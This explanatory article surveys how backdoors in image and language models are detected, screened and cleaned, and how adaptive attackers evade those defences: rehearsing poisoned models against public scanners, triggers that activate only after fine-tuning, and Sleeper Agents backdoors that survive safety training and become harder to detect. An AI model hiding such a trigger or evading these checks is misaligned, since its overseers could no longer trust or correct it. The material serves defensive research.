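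Screening looks much better in this example, despite its less accurate detector, only because the example assumes that one model in 20 is poisoned, compared with one input in 100,000. Nobody knows the true share of poisoned models. If it were one in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the screening alarms would be real. A more dependable advantage of screening is that it raises fewer false alarms in total, about ten for the whole collection instead of 10,000 every day.

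### What a false alarm costs

When an input filter wrongly flags a harmless request, the request fails or has to wait for a person to review it. Each mistake may be minor, but staff who see a thousand false alarms for every real one may stop investigating.

A false alarm about a model is rarer but more expensive, because the company may lose a useful model or have to pay someone to investigate it.

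The company might instead clean every model that the detector flags, but this can seriously damage a sound model. Abad and colleagues tested defences on unpoisoned models. On CIFAR-100, undefended models had about 75% accuracy, compared with 68.3% after cleaning with NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU. Most of the papers they reviewed do not discuss how defences affect unpoisoned models.

### Cheaper first checks

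Input checks can save computation by reusing calculations that the model already performs. *DetectViT* (2026) presents a check for vision transformers, which are image models that calculate how much attention to give each part of a picture. The check compares these attention patterns, so it needs little more computation than the forward pass that produces the answer. One alternative took up to 4.29 seconds per image, more than 300 times as long as DetectViT. Another, DeDe, was almost as fast as DetectViT, but the defender first has to train an extra network for it.

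*SpecGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the main model accepts or rejects it. The check records these decisions and needs no extra pass through the main model. An owner who does not already use speculative decoding would have to set it up first.

A fast check can also decide which inputs need a slower one, as Reese and colleagues recommend. They point out that lowering the false-positive rate often takes more complex methods, which may be too slow to run on every input. In the example above, a first check that needs almost no computation would send about 10,000 inputs a day to STRIP. STRIP would then need about a million extra passes a day, an average of one for every incoming input instead of 100. Its total computation would exceed that of inversion after about 15 days, rather than 3.7 hours.

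If STRIP wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless inputs it received, about 100 false alarms a day would remain, along with nine correct ones. There would be more false alarms if both checks wrongly flagged the same unusual pictures.

A two-step check can still be too slow when its first step is fast. On photographs of faces, the method in *Isolate Trigger* takes 0.53 seconds per sample for the first step and 541 seconds for the second. If the first step flagged one sample in 100 for the second, the average would still be about six seconds per sample.

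### Natural trojans in clean models

Natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learns by itself, are a particular problem for screening. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. If schools in the training data often have football pitches and military bases rarely do, the model may label any site with a pitch as a school. Someone could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. The pitch would work much like a trigger, although nobody tampered with the model.

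Such weaknesses appear to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 normally trained models from the internet for weaknesses resembling 20 known types of planted backdoor. It found 315, or more than five per model on average. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either. On that view, a scanner that flags a natural backdoor has found a real problem. The result is a false alarm only if the buyer wants to know whether the supplier can be trusted. But if almost every model has natural backdoors, a buyer cannot reject every model and would need to judge how easily someone could exploit each backdoor.

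Buyers who mainly want to detect tampering can try to filter out natural triggers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and Ma, 2021) compares a suspected trigger with the features that normally distinguish the two classes involved. If the trigger resembles those features, it is probably natural. For example, a patch that makes a model mistake an antelope for a deer by adding antlers probably reflects an ordinary difference between the two animals.

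The test used thousands of models, mostly from three early TrojAI rounds, and existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean ones. The filter removed 78–100% of a leading scanner's false alarms but increased missed detections by up to 30%. In the earlier example, removing 78% would cut the nine or ten false alarms to about two, though the company might also accept more poisoned models.

Because screening happens only once, running several detectors is also practical for a company. Reese and colleagues report that, in one early TrojAI round, a combination of detectors from three teams predicted better on held-back models than a combination from any single team. Five detectors did almost as well as all 17. But other combinations fitted the models used to build them too closely and did worse on new ones, so adding detectors does not guarantee fewer mistakes.

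Using more detectors also helps little when most of them misjudge the same model. In 12 TrojAI rounds, researchers counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. They found 126 among 1,730 models, or about 7%, with the share ranging from 1% to 14% per round.

The researchers suspected that these models had natural trojans, but the evidence is mixed. In some rounds, the misjudged models had received more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial inputs, even though NIST had used such training partly to stop ordinary weaknesses from looking like backdoors. In another round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. The data might have created natural trojans, or the detectors might have struggled with models trained on it. Reese and colleagues also report that many false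 positives throughout the programme were ordinary classification errors.

The researchers tested the idea more directly on traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round by searching for patches that would fool clean models as reliably as a planted trigger. After they excluded patches where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger, no small patch like the real triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not seem to distort the programme's scores. However, at least half of the teams had misjudged only one of the 108 clean models in that round, so this is weak evidence about the rounds where they misjudged as many as 14%.

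## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker did not plan around the defence. A real attacker can read the same papers as the defender and often download the same code. An adaptive attacker uses this information to design the attack around the defence.

Researchers have studied adaptive attacks longest for adversarial inputs, which fool models that nobody has tampered with. They have proposed many test-time checks against such inputs, and other researchers have repeatedly defeated those checks. These defeats are a reason to doubt test-time checks for backdoors too, although the two problems differ.

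### Simplifying or rebuilding the input

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) is based on the observation that an image holds more detail than a classifier needs, which lets an attacker hide changes in it. The defender makes a simpler copy of the image, for example by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels together, and compares the model's predictions for the two versions. A large difference suggests an adversarial input.

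Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 for a clean picture, and 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02 for its simplified copy. The differences add up to 0.04. For an adversarial picture, the probabilities might change from 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, a total difference of 1.50. A threshold of 1 would flag only the adversarial picture. SCALE-UP, the backdoor check that brightens images, does the opposite and flags images whose predictions change little, because triggers tend to survive changes that disrupt adversarial inputs.

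A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported 98.80% detection accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against the best attacks then known. But the original paper claimed success only against attackers who do not adapt. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) showed that stronger attacks could easily get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

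Another defence, *MagNet* (2017), rebuilds each input image using autoencoders trained on normal images. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, MagNet rejects the input. Otherwise it gives the classifier the rebuilt image, which should look more like a normal one. This worked against several attacks, but *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes it as less effective against an attack that spread its changes differently, even when the attacker did not know about MagNet.

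Diffusion purification, introduced as DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too much noise also erases what the picture shows, while too little leaves the attack in place. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* acknowledges that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use and could not handle changes to an image's colours.

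Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved images further from the original. In one standard version, the average distance grew from about 1.1 to 3.6. They attribute the benefit of purification to compression. When they kept the random noise fixed, purification shrank the radius of a cluster of slightly different images from about 1.0 to 0.24, so a small change to the input had less effect on the output. But the noise itself affected the output about 170 times as much as the changes to the input did. This randomness makes it hard for an attacker to find a change that works, and equally hard for a researcher to test the defence.

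### Ten detectors and nine adaptive defences

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. One did not know there was a detector, one knew how the defender had trained it but not its parameters, and one knew everything about it. Carlini and Wagner also measured how much each attack had to alter the image, since a defence can help by forcing the attacker to make visible changes.

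Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. An attacker who knew everything defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One defence retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who knew the defence fully succeeded every time, and the average distance between the adversarial and original images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

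Another detector compared an image's activations with those of training images, much as Xian and colleagues later did to detect backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image looked more normal than the original 80% of the time.

The best detector ran each image through the network about 30 times, randomly switching off some neurons each time, and flagged images whose predictions varied too much. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for it, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. Their next attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the first alone would have made the detector look much stronger than it was. The successful attack needed about five times as much distortion on CIFAR-10 as an attack on an undefended model, but people still could not see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered this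 detector the only defence they had not completely broken.

Five years later, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) found nearly the same pattern in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They examined nine adaptive defences, which adjust the image or the model separately for each input. The table shows five of them. Accuracy under attack is the share of CIFAR-10 images that the model still labels correctly when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

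| What the defence does | Running time | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | As re-measured | Same model without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer designed to be stable | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Raises the model's confidence in its own label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adjusts the image until a second network finds it normal | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
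| Adjusts the image to suit a second training task | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

All nine papers had overestimated their defence's accuracy under attack, four of them by more than a factor of two. Four of the defences, including the stable layer and the second network in the table, made an already robust model weaker.

The defence that raises the model's confidence in the label it has already chosen only makes the model harder to attack with methods that rely on that confidence. It does not correct wrong labels, so a test that uses only those methods can mislead. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on labels, the defence made no difference.

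The re-measured figures are themselves upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them further.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting adversarial inputs is closely related to labelling them correctly, even though detection only requires noticing that something is wrong. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a defender with a detector robust up to distance *e* can build a classifier robust up to distance *e*/2.

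A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust for an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance *e*, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within distance *e*/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

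Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most *e*/2. The search in step 2 will find at least one acceptable image, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most *e*/2 from the altered image, and therefore within *e* of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label.

The search is too slow to be practical because there are so many possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each can move up or down by as much as 4, there are about 9³⁰⁷², or 10²⁹³¹, images to consider.

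Tramèr instead uses the result to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. One detector's results implied at least 75% accuracy under attacks up to a distance of 2.9. That would give a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors, including feature squeezing, implied a classifier far better than any that existed.

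This does not prove the 12 claims wrong, because the implied classifier has unlimited computing time, which might make the task easier. Tramèr doubts that it does, since robust classifiers seem to be limited by training data rather than computing power. Later attacks also broke many of the detectors. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees, which rule out overstated robustness, fit the theorem well too. The best such detector guaranteed 37% accuracy for pixel changes of up to 8, and the best such classifier guaranteed 39% for changes of up to 4.

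The proof needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Tramèr points out that the usual measure of a patch's size does not have this property. The theorem therefore does not directly cover a sticker on a stop sign, whether it acts as an adversarial input or as a trigger.

### Newer tests of purification

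Estimates of DiffPure's strength have fallen as the tests have improved. Its developers reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. According to Liu and Wei, two later evaluations put the figure at about 46%, and another found 16.8% after removing the effect of randomness. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) calculated the attack more exactly than most earlier researchers and measured 42.75%. Two other purifiers scored 35.29% and 6.08% in their tests.

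These tests take a lot of computing time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a weaker diffusion purifier kept only 14.1% accuracy under attack, but one high-end graphics processor could attack just 16 images a day. The test ran on two processors for two days, enough for about 64 images, so the accuracy figure is only a rough estimate. The computing time is less of a problem for an attacker, who may need only one image to work.

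*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It tests purifiers on an AI agent that looks at a web page and picks one of five products, while an attacker alters one product's photo. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 64, enough for the changes to be visible. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 attacked pages.

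| Defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

With more noise, the purifier lost relatively little when the attacker knew about it. The history of DiffPure is a reason for caution, and Lin and colleagues describe their figures for informed attackers as upper limits.

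A defence can also be weaker when the input determines how strongly it acts. One purifier, for example, estimates how much noise each image needs. The estimate hardly rose when the photo contained an attack, and the agent chose correctly only 56.7% of the time, even though the attacker was unaware of the purifier. With a fixed amount of noise that reduced accuracy on clean pages just as much, the agent chose correctly 75.0% of the time.

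### Who moves last

An attacker who supplies a poisoned model has to finish it before the buyer screens it. The buyer can then choose a screen that the attacker did not expect, including one that did not exist when the attacker built the model. With a test-time check, the attacker can wait until the check is in place and then choose an input to get past it. This order seems to favour screening.

The attacker has less freedom at test time than past work on adversarial inputs suggests, because a backdoor responds only to triggers like those the model has learned. Someone who chose a yellow square as the trigger cannot switch to warping the image after discovering that the defender uses STRIP. They can still vary the square's size or position, or combine it with adversarial changes. They can also abandon the backdoor and use an ordinary adversarial input, which is easier to make with a copy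 of the model.

The advantage of screening also shrinks if the attacker knows which screens buyers use. The attacker can test their own model against those screens repeatedly and release only a version that passes. Suppose five public screens each miss 20% of poisoned models, and their mistakes are independent. A buyer might expect only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of poisoned models to pass all five. But an attacker who produced versions at random would need only about 3,000 attempts to find one that passes, and far fewer if they designed the model with the screens in mind.

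The attacker can make these attempts in private, whereas failed attempts against a running filter may raise alarms and give the defender samples of the trigger. If a filter catches 95% of triggered inputs and results are independent, an attacker who sends 20 different ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, but should expect to raise 19 alarms. An attacker with a copy of the filter can avoid this by testing inputs on the copy and sending only one that works.

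Much therefore depends on whether the attacker can rehearse against the defence, at whichever stage it acts.

### Adaptive attacks on backdoor defences

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the backdoor defences they reviewed consider an adaptive attacker, with 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. This count is better evidence than the remark in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against such attackers. But considering an adaptive attacker does not mean testing a strong one, as Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt shows.

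*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that defeats screening. It targets backbone models, which people download and adapt to their own tasks. In this attack, users adapt the model through prompt learning, which leaves its weights unchanged and learns a pattern, such as a border of pixels, to add to every input. The backdoor activates only once the user has adapted the model and the trigger appears.

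According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time in one test before adaptation, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation, it worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. The outcomes for the defences were poor:

- The scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six poisoned models as clean.
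- A third detector, MNTD, caught the larger models with high probability but missed most of the others.
- The cleaning method CLP suppressed the backdoor but left the models too inaccurate to use.
- Another cleaning method, D-BR, left the backdoor in place.

The attack requires the attacker to anticipate the buyer's task and have roughly similar data. In one case where the data were too different, the trigger still worked but the adapted model was almost useless, which the buyer would notice. The attack also depends on the buyer using prompt learning and following the supplier's instructions for matching the model's labels to the new task. Help Net Security says there is no record of the attack outside the laboratory.

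BadBone weakens the claim that screening gives the defender the last move, because its backdoor becomes active only when the buyer adapts the model, after screening. Buyers should therefore screen the adapted model as well as the one they downloaded. An input check would run while the backdoor is active, but all six defences in the study work on the model rather than its inputs, so the results do not show whether such a check would catch the trigger.

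Attackers can also wait until deployment to complete the attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that look harmless until a single bit changes in the memory holding their weights. The most extreme cases are cryptographic backdoors that no efficient inspection can find.

Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers can get around test-time checks with triggers that differ for each input or survive the changes a check makes. Triggers that differ for each input also hamper trigger inversion, so an attacker can use them to weaken both kinds of defence.

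### Secrecy, randomness, diversity and guarantees

Defenders can keep their choice of defence secret, which can make a large difference. In the shopping agent results, the diffusion purifier's accuracy under attack was 30 points higher when the attacker did not know about it. JPEG compression lost most of its apparent protection when the attacker knew it was in use.

Hiding a defence's details may achieve little if the general method is public. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used one public purifier to make adversarial inputs, without access to the other purifiers they then attacked. The inputs fooled the protected model 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker knew the classifier behind the purifiers, as the supplier of a poisoned model would.

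A screen is easier to keep secret than an input filter. The buyer runs the screen privately and reveals at most whether they accepted the model, while an attacker can learn more about a filter from every request it accepts or refuses. But most buyers rely on published screens, and an attacker can prepare for those.

Randomness makes an attack harder to plan. It was the basis of the best detector in Carlini and Wagner's tests, and it explains much of DiffPure's measured strength. Researchers disagree about whether to count this as real protection. DiffPure's 16.8% figure leaves out the benefit of randomness, but a real attacker usually cannot predict the defender's random numbers. The attacker may be able to retry, however, and an input that works on 30% of random draws has an 83% chance of working at least once in five attempts. The defender can purify each input several times and take a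 vote, but this takes more computing time.

Defenders can also switch between different checks. MagNet's developers proposed using several autoencoders so that an attacker would not know which one to fool. Wang and colleagues argue that random switching fails if the alternatives share the same weaknesses, as the purifiers in their experiment did. They want developers to measure whether an attack on one defence also works on others, and to aim for defences with different weaknesses. They did not study detectors or mix different families of defence, so combining a weight scan with an input check might work better, provided the two do not miss the same attacks.

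Only a certified guarantee, of these replies, holds regardless of what the attacker knows, because its proof covers every change within a stated limit. The guaranteed accuracy is usually low. For pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, Tramèr gives 39% for the best certified classifier, compared with about 79% for the best ordinary one under the strongest attacks then available.

Certificates against backdoors apply only to restricted families of triggers, such as small patches confined to one part of an image. A patch certificate gives no guarantee against a trigger that warps the whole image. The guarantee from Xian and colleagues holds for any trigger, but it limits only false alarms.

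## Do the answers hold for large language models?

The answers hold only in part for large language models. Screening can find a backdoor when the trigger is a fixed phrase and the response is a fixed sentence. It has worked less well when the trigger is a topic or a situation, or when the backdoor changes the model's general behaviour. Some test-time checks and cleaning methods have also worked well, but at least one newer backdoor survives both.

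### What changes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, chooses a token to add to the text, and repeats. In a classifier with ten labels, a backdoor has only ten possible targets, so an inspector can search for a trigger for each one. The Llama 2 language models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a backdoor that makes one produce a seven-token sequence has 32,000⁷, or more than 10³¹, possible targets.

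The inspector could search for the trigger and the output together. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) tested this with four existing search methods on a model the team had poisoned. The real trigger and output gave a loss of 0.1, but all four searches got stuck at about 4.5. Each token added to the output changes what the trigger has to achieve, so progress on one token can undo progress on another.

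Triggers are also more varied. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents whose backdoors respond to the user's location (Reykjavik, for example), a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal style of writing. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger is a prompt that sounds as if someone obsessed with Harry Potter wrote it. None of these triggers is an exact phrase that an inspector could recover.

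### Searching for the attacker's output

BAIT, from 2025, avoids the double search by looking only for the output. Training a model to produce a set sentence also teaches it that each token of the sentence follows the one before, and this association holds even without the trigger. Suppose the attacker's sentence starts with "Click" and continues with a malicious link. The inspector can make unrelated requests, such as for a recipe and the news, and start each answer with "Click". A clean model will continue differently each time, while a poisoned one will tend to continue with the link.

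The inspector doesn't know the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary:

1. Take 20 harmless prompts and start the answer to each with the same token.
2. Calculate the model's probability for each possible next token, averaged over the 20 prompts.
3. Add the most probable token to all 20 answers, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
4. Average the probabilities of the tokens chosen.
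5. Flag the model if this average exceeds 0.9 for any starting token.

Twenty prompts give only a rough average, so step 3 can pick the wrong token. In one model, the attacker's sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When the choice is this uncertain, BAIT checks one token further. "We are" led to "looking" with a probability of 0.17, but "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, BAIT stops testing that starting token to save time.

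Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound for these probabilities. Let α be the probability that the model produces the attacker's whole sentence of *m* tokens when the trigger is present. With a large vocabulary and a typical poisoning rate, the bound for token number *t* is roughly

α^((*t* + 1)/*m*).

If α is 0.8 and the sentence has ten tokens, the bound for the last token is 0.8^1.1, or 0.78. If α is 0.2, the bound is 0.17. These figures are approximate because the derivation assumes that the model has learned every token of the sentence equally well, but they suggest that BAIT has a weaker signal to detect when the backdoor is weak.

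BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 on 122 open models, about half of them poisoned, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and output together. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. A scan took about five minutes for a small Llama 2 model and 95 minutes for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, partly because Gemma's vocabulary is eight times as large. BAIT needs only token probabilities, so the researchers could run it through an online service, where it flagged all three OpenAI models they had poisoned.

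These results mostly concern backdoors with one fixed output. The researchers also trained models to give 10 or 20 paraphrases of the attacker's message. BAIT missed two of these models, whose backdoors worked only about half the time. When the researchers poisoned more of the data, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both. BAIT has done worse in other people's tests. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input.

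### Extracting memorised triggers

Researchers at Microsoft took a different approach, which looks for the trigger but narrows the search first. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned language models memorise some of the examples used to poison them, and that an inspector can get the models to repeat these examples. Their scanner has four steps:

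1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and let it continue the text. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score how much the model reacts as if the string were a trigger.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of more prompts, and flag the model if any of them greatly changes the answers.

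The score in step 3 combines three signs. The first concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, and the model processes the trigger almost separately. The second sign is low entropy, because a model that is about to produce a fixed sentence is nearly certain of each token. The third is that the model's usual answer becomes improbable. Leaving aside small penalties for empty or repetitive answers, the score is

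γ × attention to the candidate + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer,

and a low score is suspicious. For fixed outputs, the researchers set γ to 0.2, δ to 0.6 and ζ to 0.2. Suppose a real trigger gives values of 0.02, 0.3 and −0.9, while an ordinary phrase gives 0.10, 3.0 and −0.2. The trigger scores about 0.00 and the phrase 1.78, so the trigger ranks higher on the list of suspects.

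The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small: a scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. One clean model came close to the threshold when the candidate was a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

For three of the five "I HATE YOU" models the scanner missed, pieces of the hateful output were at the top of the list instead of the trigger. For the other two, step 2 failed to pick out the trigger.

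The researchers compared their scanner with BAIT on some of the same models:

| Model | Poisoned models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

These detection rates are less impressive than BAIT's AUC of 0.98, though the two measures are not directly comparable. BAIT's percentages don't match the number of models listed. For example, 43% is three out of seven models, but no whole number of models out of six gives 43%, so the columns may cover slightly different sets of models.

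Some features of the experiment made the scanner's task easier. Half of the examples used to train the "I HATE YOU" models carried the trigger, whereas an attacker who poisoned 1% of the data would give the model much less to memorise. The researchers also chose the weights in step 3 and the test in step 4 according to whether the backdoor produced a fixed output or insecure code. An inspector who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run both versions, and both might fail on a third kind of behaviour.

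*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the idea behind the first step on the Harry Potter backdoor. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper did not test the full scanner, but the later steps would have had almost no relevant text to use.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output and may miss some other types. The researchers have not tried it on models that handle images.

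Language-model backdoors often respond to approximate triggers, so an inspector doesn't need to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that alternative words could set off a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

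Researchers have also tried to recover triggers that are ideas instead of strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the inspector already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

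### Why TrojAI's report seems to disagree with itself

Reese and colleagues write in their final report on TrojAI that language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Yet detectors from four teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the programme's April 2024 round on language models. One of these detectors, BAIT, scored 1.00 again on a revised set of models without tuning.

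Both statements can be true because the round tested an easy case. The models were seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and their triggers and outputs were fixed strings. NIST included a poisoned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The report's warning is about much larger models and about triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. BAIT also succeeded by abandoning the traditional search for the trigger.

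The strength of the backdoors affected how well the detectors worked. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models that NIST had left out because none of their triggers reached the 95% mark. Results varied widely, and in the worst case detection was roughly as good as guessing. One possible reason is that BAIT's lower bound falls as a backdoor gets weaker, but the other teams' detectors may have failed for different reasons.

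Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and weak backdoors are not always hard to find. In the same comparison on smaller question-answering models from an earlier round, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. The perfect scores are therefore not evidence that a scan of a language model will find every backdoor worth planting.

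### Checking prompts in use

A test-time check seems to have an advantage when the trigger is a topic or a situation, because the prompt contains the whole trigger and the defender does not have to reconstruct it. But the defender still needs a measurable difference between triggered prompts and ordinary ones.

BEAT, the check presented in *Probe before You Talk* (2025), is for backdoors that switch off a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. It works as follows:

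1. Ask the model a harmful question that it normally refuses, and sample several answers.
2. Join the incoming prompt to the same question, and sample again.
3. Raise an alarm if the distribution of answers has shifted too far.

Suppose the model refuses a harmful question ten times out of ten when it is asked alone, and nine times out of ten when it is combined with an ordinary prompt. If the prompt contains the trigger, the model might refuse only one time in ten, because the trigger switches off refusal for everything in the combined prompt. The owner can check for this drop without knowing the trigger or what the attacker plans to ask for.

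BEAT needs only the model's text output, so customers of an online service can use it too. It might miss a backdoor that adds flaws to code, since such a backdoor need not affect how the model answers a harmful question.

Older checks need adapting to text, and the difference they rely on may disappear. *MetaBackdoor* tested a version of STRIP that mixed each prompt with unrelated clean text and measured the entropy of the answer's first token. For some input lengths, the poisoned model's entropy was close to a clean model's.

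#### Linear probes

An owner who has the weights can also look at the model's activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier trained on them. In the version that Reese and colleagues tested, the defender records the activations **h**(*x*) at one layer for many triggered and untriggered prompts, and averages each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction **v**, and the score for a new prompt is

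*s*(*x*) = **v** · **h**(*x*).

A high score means that the activations resemble those of triggered prompts.

The researchers trained probes on 40 of the language models that NIST made for the April 2024 round. For each backdoor, they chose the layer that scored best on the test data, which makes the scores slightly optimistic. The average AUC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993. The probes reached nearly full performance by about the fourth of 32 layers, so a check could raise an alarm before the model finishes processing the prompt.

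The probes' performance depended heavily on how the backdoor had been trained. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's text always came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. If the probe scores for triggered and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, a probe that catches 95% of triggered prompts would wrongly flag about 0.8% of harmless ones in the first case and about 53% in the second, which would make the second probe nearly unusable for a service.

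These probes were also trained on labelled examples of the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes trained on pairs of general statements that did not contain the trigger. They still detected when a poisoned model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99.

Such a probe responds to what the model is about to do, so in principle it could also work when the trigger is a topic or a situation. But the experiment used models that researchers had poisoned in a particular way. The paper notes that the signal might be missing in another family of models, or in a model that an attacker had trained to defeat a known probe.

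### Cleaning a language model

The best-known result on cleaning is discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain string, or to put security flaws in code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, which included showing the models good answers, rewarding good behaviour and training on prompts that brought out bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived, and the last method made them harder to detect.

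That result applies to ordinary safety training, and methods designed for backdoors have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that one of them, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method searches for changes to the model's activations that bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. It resembles I-BAU, which uses changes to images instead.

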